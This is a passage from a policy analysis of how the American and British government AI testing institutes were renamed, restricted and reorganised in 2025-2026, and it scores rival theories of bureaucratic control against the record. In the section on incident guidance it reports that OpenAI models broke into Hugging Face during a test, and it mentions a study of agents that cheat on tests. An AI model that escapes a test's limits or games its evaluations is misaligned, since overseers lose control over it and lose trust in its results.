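The same Journal report said that administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while they put Trump's order of 2 June into effect. It said the center continued to test models and share its findings inside the government. It also said some officials were upset with Cairncross and thought the order had directed a new group to do work the center was already doing. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, neither confirmed nor denied the halt in publication. She replied that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda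 and that the whole administration was "working closely together".

OpenAI sided with the center and called for it to have more money and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, praised the center's testing to reporters. Companies have good reason to prefer the center as a tester because it has no power to delay a release, whereas analysts told the Journal that national security officials might slow the deployment of a model they thought risky. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser, warned that overzealous testing could slow companies down whichever body did it.

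The halt was also less complete than the Journal's account implied, since CAISI published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in the second half of July. Both came out within the 60 days that the order allowed for designing the new tests, so officials did not hold back every assessment until that work was finished. They may have made an exception for Chinese models or relaxed the instruction for a time. NIST's news list shows no later model assessments, and in November Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. The longer gap in publication therefore began in late July, about six weeks after the reported instruction.

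### Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of concerns about their usefulness in cyber attacks. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide within hours (Washington Examiner, *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*). The department lifted the controls after about two weeks, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*, or nearly three, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

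CAISI is part of the department that imposed the controls, and its staff seem to have tested the affected model days before it went offline. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. Transformer nonetheless concluded that the tests had little influence on the decision. It cites Politico's list of seven officials who weighed in at the start, which includes Cairncross, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent but nobody from the center or NIST.

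The center had a larger part in restoring access. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, and Anthropic later said that CAISI researchers had "tested both our prior and new safeguards" and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Even then, more senior people were pressing for an outcome. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, urged Commerce to work with Anthropic to reopen access, and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council pushed for terms that suited the industry. Wiles did not usually deal with AI policy, but Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that she was receptive to Bessent's concerns about what Mythos could do to the financial sector.

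A favourable test may have made it easier for these officials to lift the controls. Outsiders cannot judge how much the test mattered, because the public account of the result came from the company that benefited from it, while the center was under instructions not to publish its own.

At about the same time, OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration, which delayed the model and then approved it. According to Transformer, the center was peripheral to that decision too. CAISI had kept pre-deployment testing and gained access to more companies, but it had little say in the decisions the testing is meant to inform. Transformer's explanation is that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to it. The center was also not part of Gold Eagle, a programme the White House launched in July to coordinate reports of software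 vulnerabilities across federal agencies, although NDTV notes that the Commerce Department took part.

### Fall's resignation and the letters from Congress

The Commerce Department confirmed on 20 July that Fall was resigning after three months, but gave no reason. An unnamed Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, but in April the department's spokesman had introduced Fall as the center's "next Director" without mentioning a time limit. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director of the center. The department expected to announce a permanent successor within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

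Lawmakers had begun asking about the center before Fall left. The Associated Press dates Congress's questions about the missing reports to August, but Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter dated 26 June. In it, Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the administration to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the center's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted the two bodies to work together. He noted that under Trump's order the NSA's director decides when it is appropriate to share the new classified assessments with developers and researchers. Budd addressed his letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and only copied it to Lutnick, so he evidently thought the White House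 controlled the center's publications.

On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick asking for the specific reasons for the changes of director, the missing notice and the block on reports, with answers due by 1 September (Khanna 2026). He wrote that, according to public reporting, the White House had ousted Fall as well as Burns. Neither Axios nor the Daily Signal, the two outlets that broke the news, reported that anyone had forced Fall out, so Khanna's claim about Fall went further than the evidence.

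Khanna's main complaint was that the center no longer published results on Chinese propaganda. Under the administration's own AI Action Plan, the center was supposed to test Chinese models for propaganda and publish the results "as appropriate". He was right that the results were missing, but the June halt cannot be the cause, because the DeepSeek evaluation published at the start of May already lacked a political score.

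Ten days before Khanna did, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI. They called the government's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and warned that customers might turn to Chinese models whose supply seemed more certain, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They asked for an unclassified explanation of the policy. CBS News found that the administration's unpublished testing framework does not require officials or companies to release the results of a review or even say that one took place. Letting CAISI publish again would therefore not, by itself, make the new reviews public.

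### From "AI" to "SI"

In September, Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or "SI", and directed the executive branch to use the new term in official documents (MeriTalk, 2026). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any person, but Trump applies the term to all existing AI, including chatbots. The center's new name therefore does not mean that it has started to study superhuman machines.

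Other agencies made the same substitution. NIST's general page on AI, created in 2017 and last modified on 30 September 2026, is titled *Super intelligence*. The National Science Foundation, which funds university research, describes itself in *Super Intelligence* as a major federal funder of "SI research". The center's second renaming was thus part of a change of vocabulary across the government, whereas the first was specific to the center, and Lutnick issued a statement of its new purpose.

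Officials added the word "Advancing" to the center's name and put innovation ahead of standards. If they meant this as a change of priorities, the center's published mission does not reflect it. The table compares the mission in Lutnick's statement of June 2025 with the version in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

| Part of the text | June 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
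|---|---|---|
| Word for the technology | "AI", nine times | "SI", nine times |
| Partner on voluntary and international standards | NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, by name | "NIST staff" |
| Risks to examine | Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, as examples of "demonstrable risks" | The same |
| Type of evaluation | Voluntary and unclassified | The same |
| Foreign policy | Resisting foreign regulation and seeking dominance in standards | The same |
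| Name of the defence ministry | Department of Defense | The same |

Apart from the new term, the only real difference is that the text no longer mentions the laboratory, which had shared the work on standards. Removing it might give the center more freedom, or it might only spare NIST from correcting the text after a reorganisation. NIST may also have made that edit before the renaming. The last row suggests that the rest of the text received little attention. The administration calls Hegseth the secretary of war, but the mission still refers to the Department of Defense, as one would expect if someone had only replaced "AI" with "SI". Slides that NIST (2026) prepared for a January workshop describe the center's purpose in the same words as today's page, with "AI" in place of "SI".

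The center's mission statement kept all its duties and added nothing on loss of control, bias or the publication of results. It still says that the center will "lead" unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, with cybersecurity as the first example, although Trump's June order had reduced the center's authority by giving the design of the government's main cyber tests to three other agencies.

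The center has also published guidance under its new name. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, the subject of a notice at the top of NIST's news list, covers what to do when something goes wrong while developers are training or testing a model. The Associated Press's statement that publication had stopped is therefore true of the center's results on particular models but not of its guidance. Such incidents had happened that summer. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test, and the company did not notice for about a week, according to a lawmakers' letter described in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Incident response is also one of the subjects closest to loss of control that the center has addressed publicly, since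 a system that breaks out of a test has exceeded the limits its makers set.

### The White House moves in

On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI and gave it 120 days, or until 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. The Hindustan Times article *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* also names as leaders Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. None of them comes from the Commerce Department. The Force reports to Trump and Wiles. Clayton said on 17 October that a central priority was deciding how companies should report incidents, and that the Force was considering making such reports compulsory. The center had been writing guidance on much the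 same subject.

On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters, in a summary carried by CNA, reported that neither the White House nor the Commerce Department could immediately be reached. The Information attributed the plan to a White House official. It also cited a senior Commerce official who said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center six months earlier, which would have been in April, the month Burns lost his job. If the Commerce official is right, the White House already had a share in running the center, with Lutnick's agreement, when it stopped the reports. But Commerce officials had an interest in presenting their loss of control over the center as something they had offered.

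The Associated Press reported on 8 November, citing two former government officials who knew of the conversations, that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI. The informal reporting may have been the first stage of the October plan or a looser arrangement in its place. Formally, nothing had changed, and Raman was still both head of NIST and acting director of the center. An informal arrangement also produces no order that a congressional committee could ask to see.

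Some critics fear that the White House will politicise the center's decisions and that officials will alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the agency that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would carry out policy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute in New York, argued that the choice of Clayton and Michael for the Force presents model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, and pushes aside the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

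Supporters of the move think that being nearer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House official who spoke to The Information said that coordination problems with Commerce had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to where officials make decisions about AI. The Fable and Mythos episode partly supports this argument, because the center's staff had tested a model and then had little part in deciding what happened to it.

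The center's distance from the White House had not protected its reports, since Cairncross reportedly stopped them while its staff still worked entirely within Commerce. But the move would make it harder for anyone at Commerce to object next time, and it would take three senior people from a staff of about 30 at most. Scientists who work close to a leader are not always silenced. Britain's institute has sat in the Cabinet Office since July, and Burnham still published its directors' warning about loss of control. But he wanted that warning heard, whereas Trump had called fears about AI a "hoax" in September. Scientists who answer to Trump's staff have less reason to expect him to publish unwelcome findings.

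### Three bills to put the center into law

Congress can write the center's existence, duties and budget into law. Three proposals in 2026 would do this in different ways.

| Proposal | What it would fix in law | Furthest point reached |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate) | The center, along with several new tasks for NIST | Introduced on 26 February |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (House) | The center and its present work, at $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 | Unanimous approval by the House science committee on 25 June |
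| Great American AI Act (House) | A center outside NIST with $100 million and a part in licensing auditors | A draft that its authors have not introduced |

The Senate bill comes from the Democrats Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper and the Republicans Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn. It revives a bill that Cantwell and Young failed to pass in 2024. According to MeriTalk, it would require NIST to develop standards for detecting and watermarking AI-generated content, and would set up a coalition with American allies to work on common standards. This would restore two lines of work that Lutnick's statement had dropped or reversed, though NIST as a whole would be responsible for the detection work. The bill would also exclude China from the standards coalitions unless China met conditions on trade.

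The House bill is narrower and has advanced further. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, would rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name. This would keep the initials CAISI and adopt "Security", the word British ministers chose in 2025. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte called the bill's $20 million "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying that nobody yet knew the right figure. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured more money but did not want to endanger the bill, whose figure was already at the appropriations committee's ceiling.

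Obernolte's bill also orders a study of whether the center should leave NIST, either to join another part of the Commerce Department or to become a separate agency within the department. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to a different department, such as Energy, State or War. They reason that Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with a tester's duty to find faults in American products. The Energy Department has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, but a move there would cut the center off from NIST's work on measurement.

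The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte drafted with the Democrat Lori Trahan, would change the center's role most. The center would license private organisations to audit AI models, and frontier developers would have to employ a licensed auditor, although they could ignore the auditor's recommendations. Having the government check the evaluators would partly answer Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, who asked in comments to the Associated Press what government testing is for if the largest companies are also hiring outside evaluators. But the draft would also override state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats would accept, and Transformer judged in July that this had all but ended its chances in the present Congress. Obernolte and Trahan have since tried to pass parts of it separately.

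None of these proposals would clearly have prevented the events of 2026. A law would make the center harder to abolish and might attract better staff. But the provisions that MeriTalk, Roll Call and Transformer describe include neither a fixed term for the director nor a duty to publish results, so a president could still replace the director and stop the center from publishing.

In mid-September ten members of the House, including Obernolte and Trahan, urged its leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. The House then left a day early for a recess that lasted until after the November elections. In the Senate, Cantwell and the Republican Mike Rounds wrote to Clayton and Kratsios to ask for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Any bill that has not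 passed both chambers when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

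## How well the theories fit the cases

By December 2026 the public record was full enough to check the predictions. In the table, "kept", "changed" and "dropped" mean the same as in the predictions. The baseline rule is that governments keep only the work that security agencies helped with in 2024.

| Function | Organisational interest | Political control | Baseline rule | Outcome in Britain | Outcome in the United States |
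|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Chemical and biological misuse | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Cyber misuse | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Loss of control and alignment | Kept | Dropped | Dropped | Kept | Changed |
| Testing methods, guidance and standards | Kept | Changed | Dropped | Kept | Changed |
| Bias and other societal harms | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Changed | Dropped |
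| Detection of AI-generated content | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Never assigned | Dropped |
| Public reporting | Kept | Changed | Dropped | Kept | Changed |
| Cooperation with foreign institutes | Kept | Changed | Dropped | Kept | Changed |
| Consultation with outside groups | Kept | Changed | Dropped | Kept | Changed |

Some outcomes needed a judgement. UK AISI stopped working on bias but expanded its research on persuasion and emotional reliance, so its societal work counts as "changed". Its consultation counts as "kept" on the basis of joint work with police, charities and academics, because little is public about its advisory board. American work on loss of control was marginal from the start. Since 2025 the center has published a study of AI agents that cheat on tests and guidance on incidents during training. Both are related to loss of control, but neither covers whether a system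 might resist its makers, so "changed" fits better than "kept" or "dropped".

### The count

A theory gets a hit for each prediction that matches the outcome. The last column shows the score for guessing that every function would be kept.

| Functions counted | Organisational interest | Political control | Baseline rule | "Everything is kept" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, all 9 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
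| United States, all 10 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Both countries, all 19 | 13 | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Britain, 5 discriminating | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| United States, 5 discriminating | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Both countries, 10 discriminating | 5 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

The two theories differ by one correct prediction, both across all functions and across those for which they predict different outcomes. But organisational interest correctly predicts nearly every outcome in Britain, and political control nearly every outcome in America. The baseline rule does worse because it predicts that both institutes would drop guidance, reporting, foreign cooperation and consultation, but neither dropped any of them.

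The guess that nothing would change is right more often than the baseline rule and comes within two correct predictions of the better theory. On the five discriminating functions, it matches the theory of organisational interest, which predicts that an institute will keep all five. The perfect score for Britain therefore shows only that little changed there, which could have happened even if the staff were indifferent.

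Political control's British score is too low for a different reason, which is that its predictions came mostly from what Trump and Vance wanted. British ministers had promised their institute a law and a permanent remit, so an analyst could reasonably have predicted "kept" for all five discriminating functions there. With that change, political control would score 17 of 19 overall. But the two theories would then make the same prediction for every British function, so only the five American discriminating functions could show which theory fits better. Political control predicted four of those correctly, and organisational interest predicted none.

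Three of political-control theory's four correct predictions are debatable. NIST's guidance on the statistics of testing would have suited either administration. The American center still belongs to the international network of institutes and tested a Chinese model jointly with the British in July 2026. The theory predicted that critics would lose their seats in NIST's consortium, but NIST expelled nobody when it relaunched the consortium with a new purpose and strict rules about what members may say. If all three functions are reclassified as "kept", organisational interest has three correct American predictions and political control has one. If loss of control is instead reclassified as "dropped", political control has all five.

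Public reporting is the only American function that cannot reasonably be recoded as "kept". A notice about testing agreements disappeared, White House officials reportedly halted the model assessments, and every model evaluation published since June 2025 has been of a Chinese model.

Changing the predictions matters less. If the organisational interest theory predicted, based on Wilson's advice on joint ventures, that foreign cooperation would be dropped, it would get one fewer British outcome right and no more American ones.

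The 19 entries also amount to far fewer than 19 independent pieces of evidence. Howard Lutnick settled several of the American ones in a single page-long statement, so listing them separately counts one decision several times. The evidence is roughly two countries and a handful of later decisions. Britain and the United States differed in their constitutions, their leaders' attitudes to AI risk, and the size and parent agencies of their institutes, and any of these four differences could explain the gap. Two countries are enough to rule out a theory that claims to hold everywhere, but too few to establish which difference mattered. The order of events within each country is more informative than the totals.

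### British work on loss of control under a security name

UK AISI expanded its research on loss of control after ministers put "Security" in its name. This counts against the baseline rule, because no security agency is on record as helping with that work in 2024. A defender of the rule could argue that an AI system nobody can stop is a threat to national security, but the rule would then fit almost any function that survived.

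The work varied little with the minister, which supports the organisational interest theory. A Conservative government gave the institute the subject in 2023, and Peter Kyle, Liz Kendall and Kanishka Narayan each oversaw it afterwards under Labour. Andy Burnham reportedly paid little attention to AI when he took office. The research continued throughout, as one would expect if the researchers were the main force behind it. But none of these politicians tried to stop it, and researchers could not have approved a £15 million alignment fund on their own.

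Kyle publicly ruled out two subjects, bias and freedom of speech. Nobody had assigned the institute to work on freedom of speech, so only bias shows how much his word mattered. As he asked, bias and discrimination disappeared from the institute's research areas, but its social scientists carried on with subjects he had not mentioned. Each theory explains part of this outcome, because the minister's word settled whether the institute would study bias, while the staff's interests shaped its work on related subjects.

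Outsiders disagreed about what the new name meant. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) argues that Britain shifted its policies away from AI safety in 2025 to align with American priorities, but it also credits the institute with extensive testing of models' ability to manipulate people, their safeguards and their effects on society. An analyst at the OECD (2026) instead read the name as reflecting a "broader mandate encompassing both safety and security risks". Tech Brew (2025) noted that Politico had found changes in the institute's wording, although the announcement said the work would stay the same. Opinio Juris is persuasive about the shift in diplomacy and wording but overstates the shift in research, where the record shows much less change.

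### American testing under tighter control

CAISI kept testing models in 2026 while the White House removed its director and reportedly stopped its reports. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer that it was continuing its testing and research as it had since the Biden years.

Organisational-interest theory fits the people who do the tests but not their superiors. Wilson expected executives to defend an agency's autonomy, and Carpenter expected outside admirers to make interference politically risky. The center had defenders at OpenAI and in both parties in Congress, yet its assessments stopped. Its reputation may help to explain why nobody closed it, but did not give it control over its own findings.

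Political-control theory fits better, because the White House used both methods Moe described. It reportedly forced out Collin Burns over his past at Anthropic, which is politicisation, and later had the center's staff report informally to a White House office, which is centralisation.

Trump's Super Intelligence Force took the second method further. In 2025 Lutnick had made the center the industry's primary point of contact in government. According to Hindustan Times, Trump announced that the Force would coordinate the government's engagement with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. If it does, the center will lose some of its contact with industry and consultation with civil society.

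The theory usually starts from a leader with settled wishes, which fits the American record poorly. Transformer describes the decision to restrict Anthropic's models as resulting from "a war of influence" among advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Officials around the national cyber director halted the reports, and other officials were reportedly upset with him. "The president controlled the center" is therefore shorthand for a contest among people who could speak in his name. The theory also needs to explain why a president who calls fears about AI a hoax allowed the testing to continue. The simplest explanation is that his officials wanted to know what the models could do but did not want the center to tell the public.

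### New words and old work

The American renaming of autumn 2026 is the clearest case of a change of vocabulary, since the center's mission statement kept the same duties and replaced "AI" with "SI". NIST also retitled its general page "Super intelligence", but the first links there still lead to pages about AI mandates from Congress and the AI Risk Management Framework.

The White House also applied the new term to old decisions. Its *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* lists three presidential orders from July and November 2025, when Trump was still saying "AI". It calls the one that promotes exports of American chips, models and standards "The American SI Stack". The site also counts orders on super intelligence across both of Trump's terms, although he adopted the phrase 20 months into the second.

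The larger American changes of 2026, to the center's leadership and publications, began between April and July, while it was still called CAISI. Someone who followed only the names would have dated the year's main change to the autumn.

A renaming can also accompany a change of purpose, as it did for NIST's consortium of outside groups. When NIST removed "Safety" from the consortium's name in May 2026, it said the move would "reflect the group's newly expanded goals" (The National, 2026). Those goals included innovation and adoption, and NIST promised to continue only "some of its previous work".

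The autumn renaming fits political-control theory, since other agencies adopted the president's term within weeks, which shows how easily a president can control words. It is weak evidence about organisational interest, because staff have no strong reason to resist a new word for the work they already do. If scientists give way on names to protect their tests, the organisational-interest theory predicts that names will change more easily than functions. But staff with no influence would also have accepted the new word, so the renaming doesn't support that prediction.

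### Institutes that kept "safety"

Japan, Canada, South Korea and Singapore are a useful comparison because their governments faced the same technology and many of the same pressures, and all four kept "safety" in the names of their institutes.

| Country | Latest use of "safety" in the name | Change in the work |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | July 2026 | Larger role in cyber evaluation and in testing advanced models |
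| Canada | December 2026 | New money for research on cyber defence |
| South Korea | June 2026 | Growing attention to malicious use; model evaluations with Anthropic |
| Singapore | July 2026 | No clear shift towards security |

Japan's institute (J-AISI) made the clearest move towards security. In June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, the Japanese government drafted a revision of its basic plan for AI that gave the institute a larger role in evaluating advanced models (Computer Weekly's *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats*, 2026). Under the plan, the institute is to assess models' cyber security capabilities and seek access to the newest models through developers and foreign governments, according to Asia Today's *日정부, AI 사이버공격 대비 강화…외국정부와 최신모델 평가 협력* (in Korean). The government also intends to use the results to press software suppliers to fix flaws. The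 cabinet adopted the revision on 14 July, with a call to "significantly strengthen" the institute (Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity*).

The growth had begun before Mythos. According to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025), a draft plan from December 2025 called for the institute's staff of roughly 30 to double "immediately". In March 2026 the institute had six teams, one of which dealt with security. Slides that J-AISI (2026) prepared for July show three teams, including one for security.

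Japanese officials could do all this without a new name because they use "safety" so broadly. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) defines AI safety as a state in which people maintain safety and fairness, protect privacy, ensure security against attack and keep systems transparent, so additional cyber work counts as safety work. The British founding paper of 2023 had also defined safety broadly, so Kyle could have expanded the institute's work on weapons and crime under the old name. He must have changed it because of how the word sounded to others, or because of what he wanted to exclude.

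The term "AI security" has no consistent definition, so J-AISI held four meetings with experts between February 2025 and January 2026 to clarify it. Eleven industry groups joined from the second meeting on. In Mahoney and Thelen's terms, Japan's addition of security work is layering, whereas Lutnick's version of the American center is closer to conversion.

When Canada's institute began in November 2024, its mandate included testing models, but officials had not yet decided which risks to test for, according to The Logic. That left it open to new priorities. In December 2026, days after an attack on federal systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations, AI minister Evan Solomon gave it C$2 million for cyber defence research (Global News, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*, 2026). He wants the institute to study attacks that use AI, strengthen the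 security of AI agents, and develop tools that detect threats earlier.

Solomon chooses his word to suit the partner. He funds a safety institute at home, but in London in October he renewed a partnership on "artificial intelligence security" (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026). The Canadian institute had also pledged $1 million to its British counterpart for joint research (BetaKit, *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*). The difference in names has evidently not prevented the two countries from working together.

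South Korea's national AI law, which took effect in January 2026, provides for an AI safety institute, according to the OECD. The British and American institutes lack this legal basis, which makes the South Korean institute's name harder to change than one a minister can replace in a speech. The institute's director, Kim Myuhng-joo, said in October 2025 that the leading institutes were shifting their focus from hypothetical threats posed by the models themselves to malicious use (Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*).

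Kim's description fits the American center but fits Britain poorly, because work on both subjects grew there. It also does not quite fit his own institute, which lists national security risks as one task of its policy section and has a separate section for fundamental research (Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization*). In June 2026 the institute agreed with Anthropic to cooperate on safety evaluations of models and autonomous agents, with cyber security covered in a separate part of the agreement, according to Digital Today (2026).

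Singapore's institute has changed the least. In 2026 it published advice on how to test a complete AI system, with its software tools and realistic users, instead of the model alone. The advice could help a bank worried about errors as much as a government worried about hackers.

The comparison shows that an institute can take on more security work without dropping "safety" from its name. Britain's institute dropped the word but kept most of its safety work. The four institutes in the comparison are imperfect controls because they started later and smaller, and none had a record of pre-deployment testing like that of the British and American institutes, so a hostile minister would have had less to dismantle.

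### The renamed network

In December 2025, the ten members of the institutes' international network agreed at a meeting in San Diego to drop "safety" from its name, changing it from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government said the new name reflects "long-term priorities and pace of AI development" (*Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

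The news service MLex reported that a draft document described a "re-focus" of the group's priorities (Hersey and Yoo (2025), *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*). MLex also reported that Kim had confirmed the change, which followed "UK-led calls" to drop the old name, and had said it was mainly meant to keep up with a changing AI landscape (Yoo (2025), *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says*).

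None of these explanations accounts for why measurement should exclude safety. A likelier reason for the network's new name, though no official has given it, is that the old one no longer described two of the most important members. Britain and the United States had both removed "safety" from their institutes' names, and a network of "safety institutes" would have been awkward for the US administration, which had made a point of dropping the word. Japan, Canada, South Korea and Singapore went along with the change but kept their own institutes' names.

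The baseline is the November 2024 mission statement, in which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) planned to work on research, testing, guidance and inclusion. Its members aimed to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and minimise harm. Members later ran joint tests, including one of how models behave in different languages, and in July 2025 released the results of two rounds.

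Since the renaming, the network has mainly published work on evaluation methods. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agreed that evaluators should state their objectives, report uncertainty and describe each test separately. In Seoul in 2026, they completed their first best-practice guidance, which is for independent testers and builds on the American document NIST AI 800-2 (UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)). Guidance was one of the network's four original aims, and the advice to test models across languages and cultures continues part of its work on inclusion.

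The network's purpose has changed more than its activities. Members now present good measurement mainly as a route to trust and adoption. They also left open whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how a model could cause harm, even though the network was founded to minimise harm. Members are still concerned with dangerous capabilities, however. The Canadian institute argues in its contribution for openness about methods, except for details that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system.

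In June 2025 Kim thought the word "Center" in CAISI's name showed that the United States intended to put the body at the centre of the network (Yoo 2025, *US move won't affect global AI safety institute network*). Yoo reported that by October Kim was saying Britain was set to take over the leadership. In December Britain took charge of the network, which had begun on American initiative, and the United States remained a member (German Marshall Fund, *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*). Kim's more modest prediction, that the American renaming would not much affect the network, held up better than his reading of the name.

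### Other explanations

The simpler theory, that the political climate shifted everywhere, probably explains some of the language in London but does not explain the renamings by itself. Lawfare describes a turn among liberal democracies in 2025 from the risks of AI to its benefits, visible in a G7 statement on AI and prosperity and at the meetings in Paris and Munich. It attributes the turn chiefly to the Trump administration's influence, along with geopolitical competition, industry pressure and AI's record of success. Japan, Canada, South Korea and Singapore faced the same climate and kept "safety" in their institutes' names, so a renaming also depended on someone in each country wanting it.

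A few determined scientists could account for much of the continuity. Both institutes kept testing through repeated changes of director, and Paul Christiano, the American center's head of AI safety, outlasted every director it has had. This explanation resembles organisational interest, but it depends on individuals rather than an agency and predicts more precisely which functions survive. Scientists can keep running tests with little help from their superiors, but they need permission to publish, write standards or negotiate abroad. In the United States, testing survived, while the functions that needed permission changed.

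The size of the American group is uncertain. News reports imply that the center had at most about 30 staff in 2026, against roughly 100 in Britain. J-AISI's status report gives about 60 and 200. The ratio is nearly the same, so the sources may be counting different things, such as technical staff only or everyone including part-timers. With either set of figures, a plan to move three senior people to the White House would test this explanation better than anything so far.

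AI companies have also wanted government testers, whatever the testers are called. Five developers have agreements with the American center. Anthropic signed a memorandum with Japan's institute in October 2025 and an agreement with South Korea's eight months later. The companies' interest helps to explain why pre-deployment testing survived in both Britain and the United States, since the testers need the companies' models. It might also explain why the American center publishes little about American models, since the companies may prefer that. But it cannot by itself explain why the two governments treated publication differently, because the same companies submit models to UK AISI, which published its findings on Mythos within a week.

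Events influenced policy more in 2026 than in 2025. Mythos preceded Japan's revised plan and Trump's order on testing, and an attack on government systems preceded Canada's new funding. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that policy may move in "punctuated equilibria", long quiet periods broken by short bursts of legislation after something frightening happens. Events explain why cyber work grew almost everywhere, whatever the institutes were called, but not the renamings of February and June 2025, which came before all of these incidents. They also don't explain why governments responded differently. In the same year, alarm about AI led Burnham to publish his scientists' warning and American officials to hold back their scientists' reports.

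Another explanation is that the two constitutions give a prime minister and a president different means of directing a unit that has no statute. J-AISI's report contrasts the British institute, placed inside a ministry to unify decisions on policy and technology, with the American arrangement, in which the State Department, the Commerce Department and NIST share the work. The American center's director answers to the head of NIST, who answers to the Commerce Secretary, while White House staff have their own lines to the president. Officials trying to steer the center have both worked through these layers and gone around them. This explanation accounts well for the form that control took, including informal reporting lines, unsigned instructions and disputes between offices.

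Constitutional powers alone do not explain the result. A British prime minister can control the institute more easily than an American president can control its US counterpart, because he normally commands a majority in the Commons and, since July 2026, has had UK AISI in the Cabinet Office. Yet British scientists publish more freely than American ones, so the likelier cause is a difference in what the two governments wanted the public to hear. This favours political-control theory, which starts from the leader's wishes. It also limits what the British case can show about organisational interest. As far as the public record shows, no minister since the renaming has tried to suppress one of the institute's findings, so nobody knows whether its staff could stop one who did.
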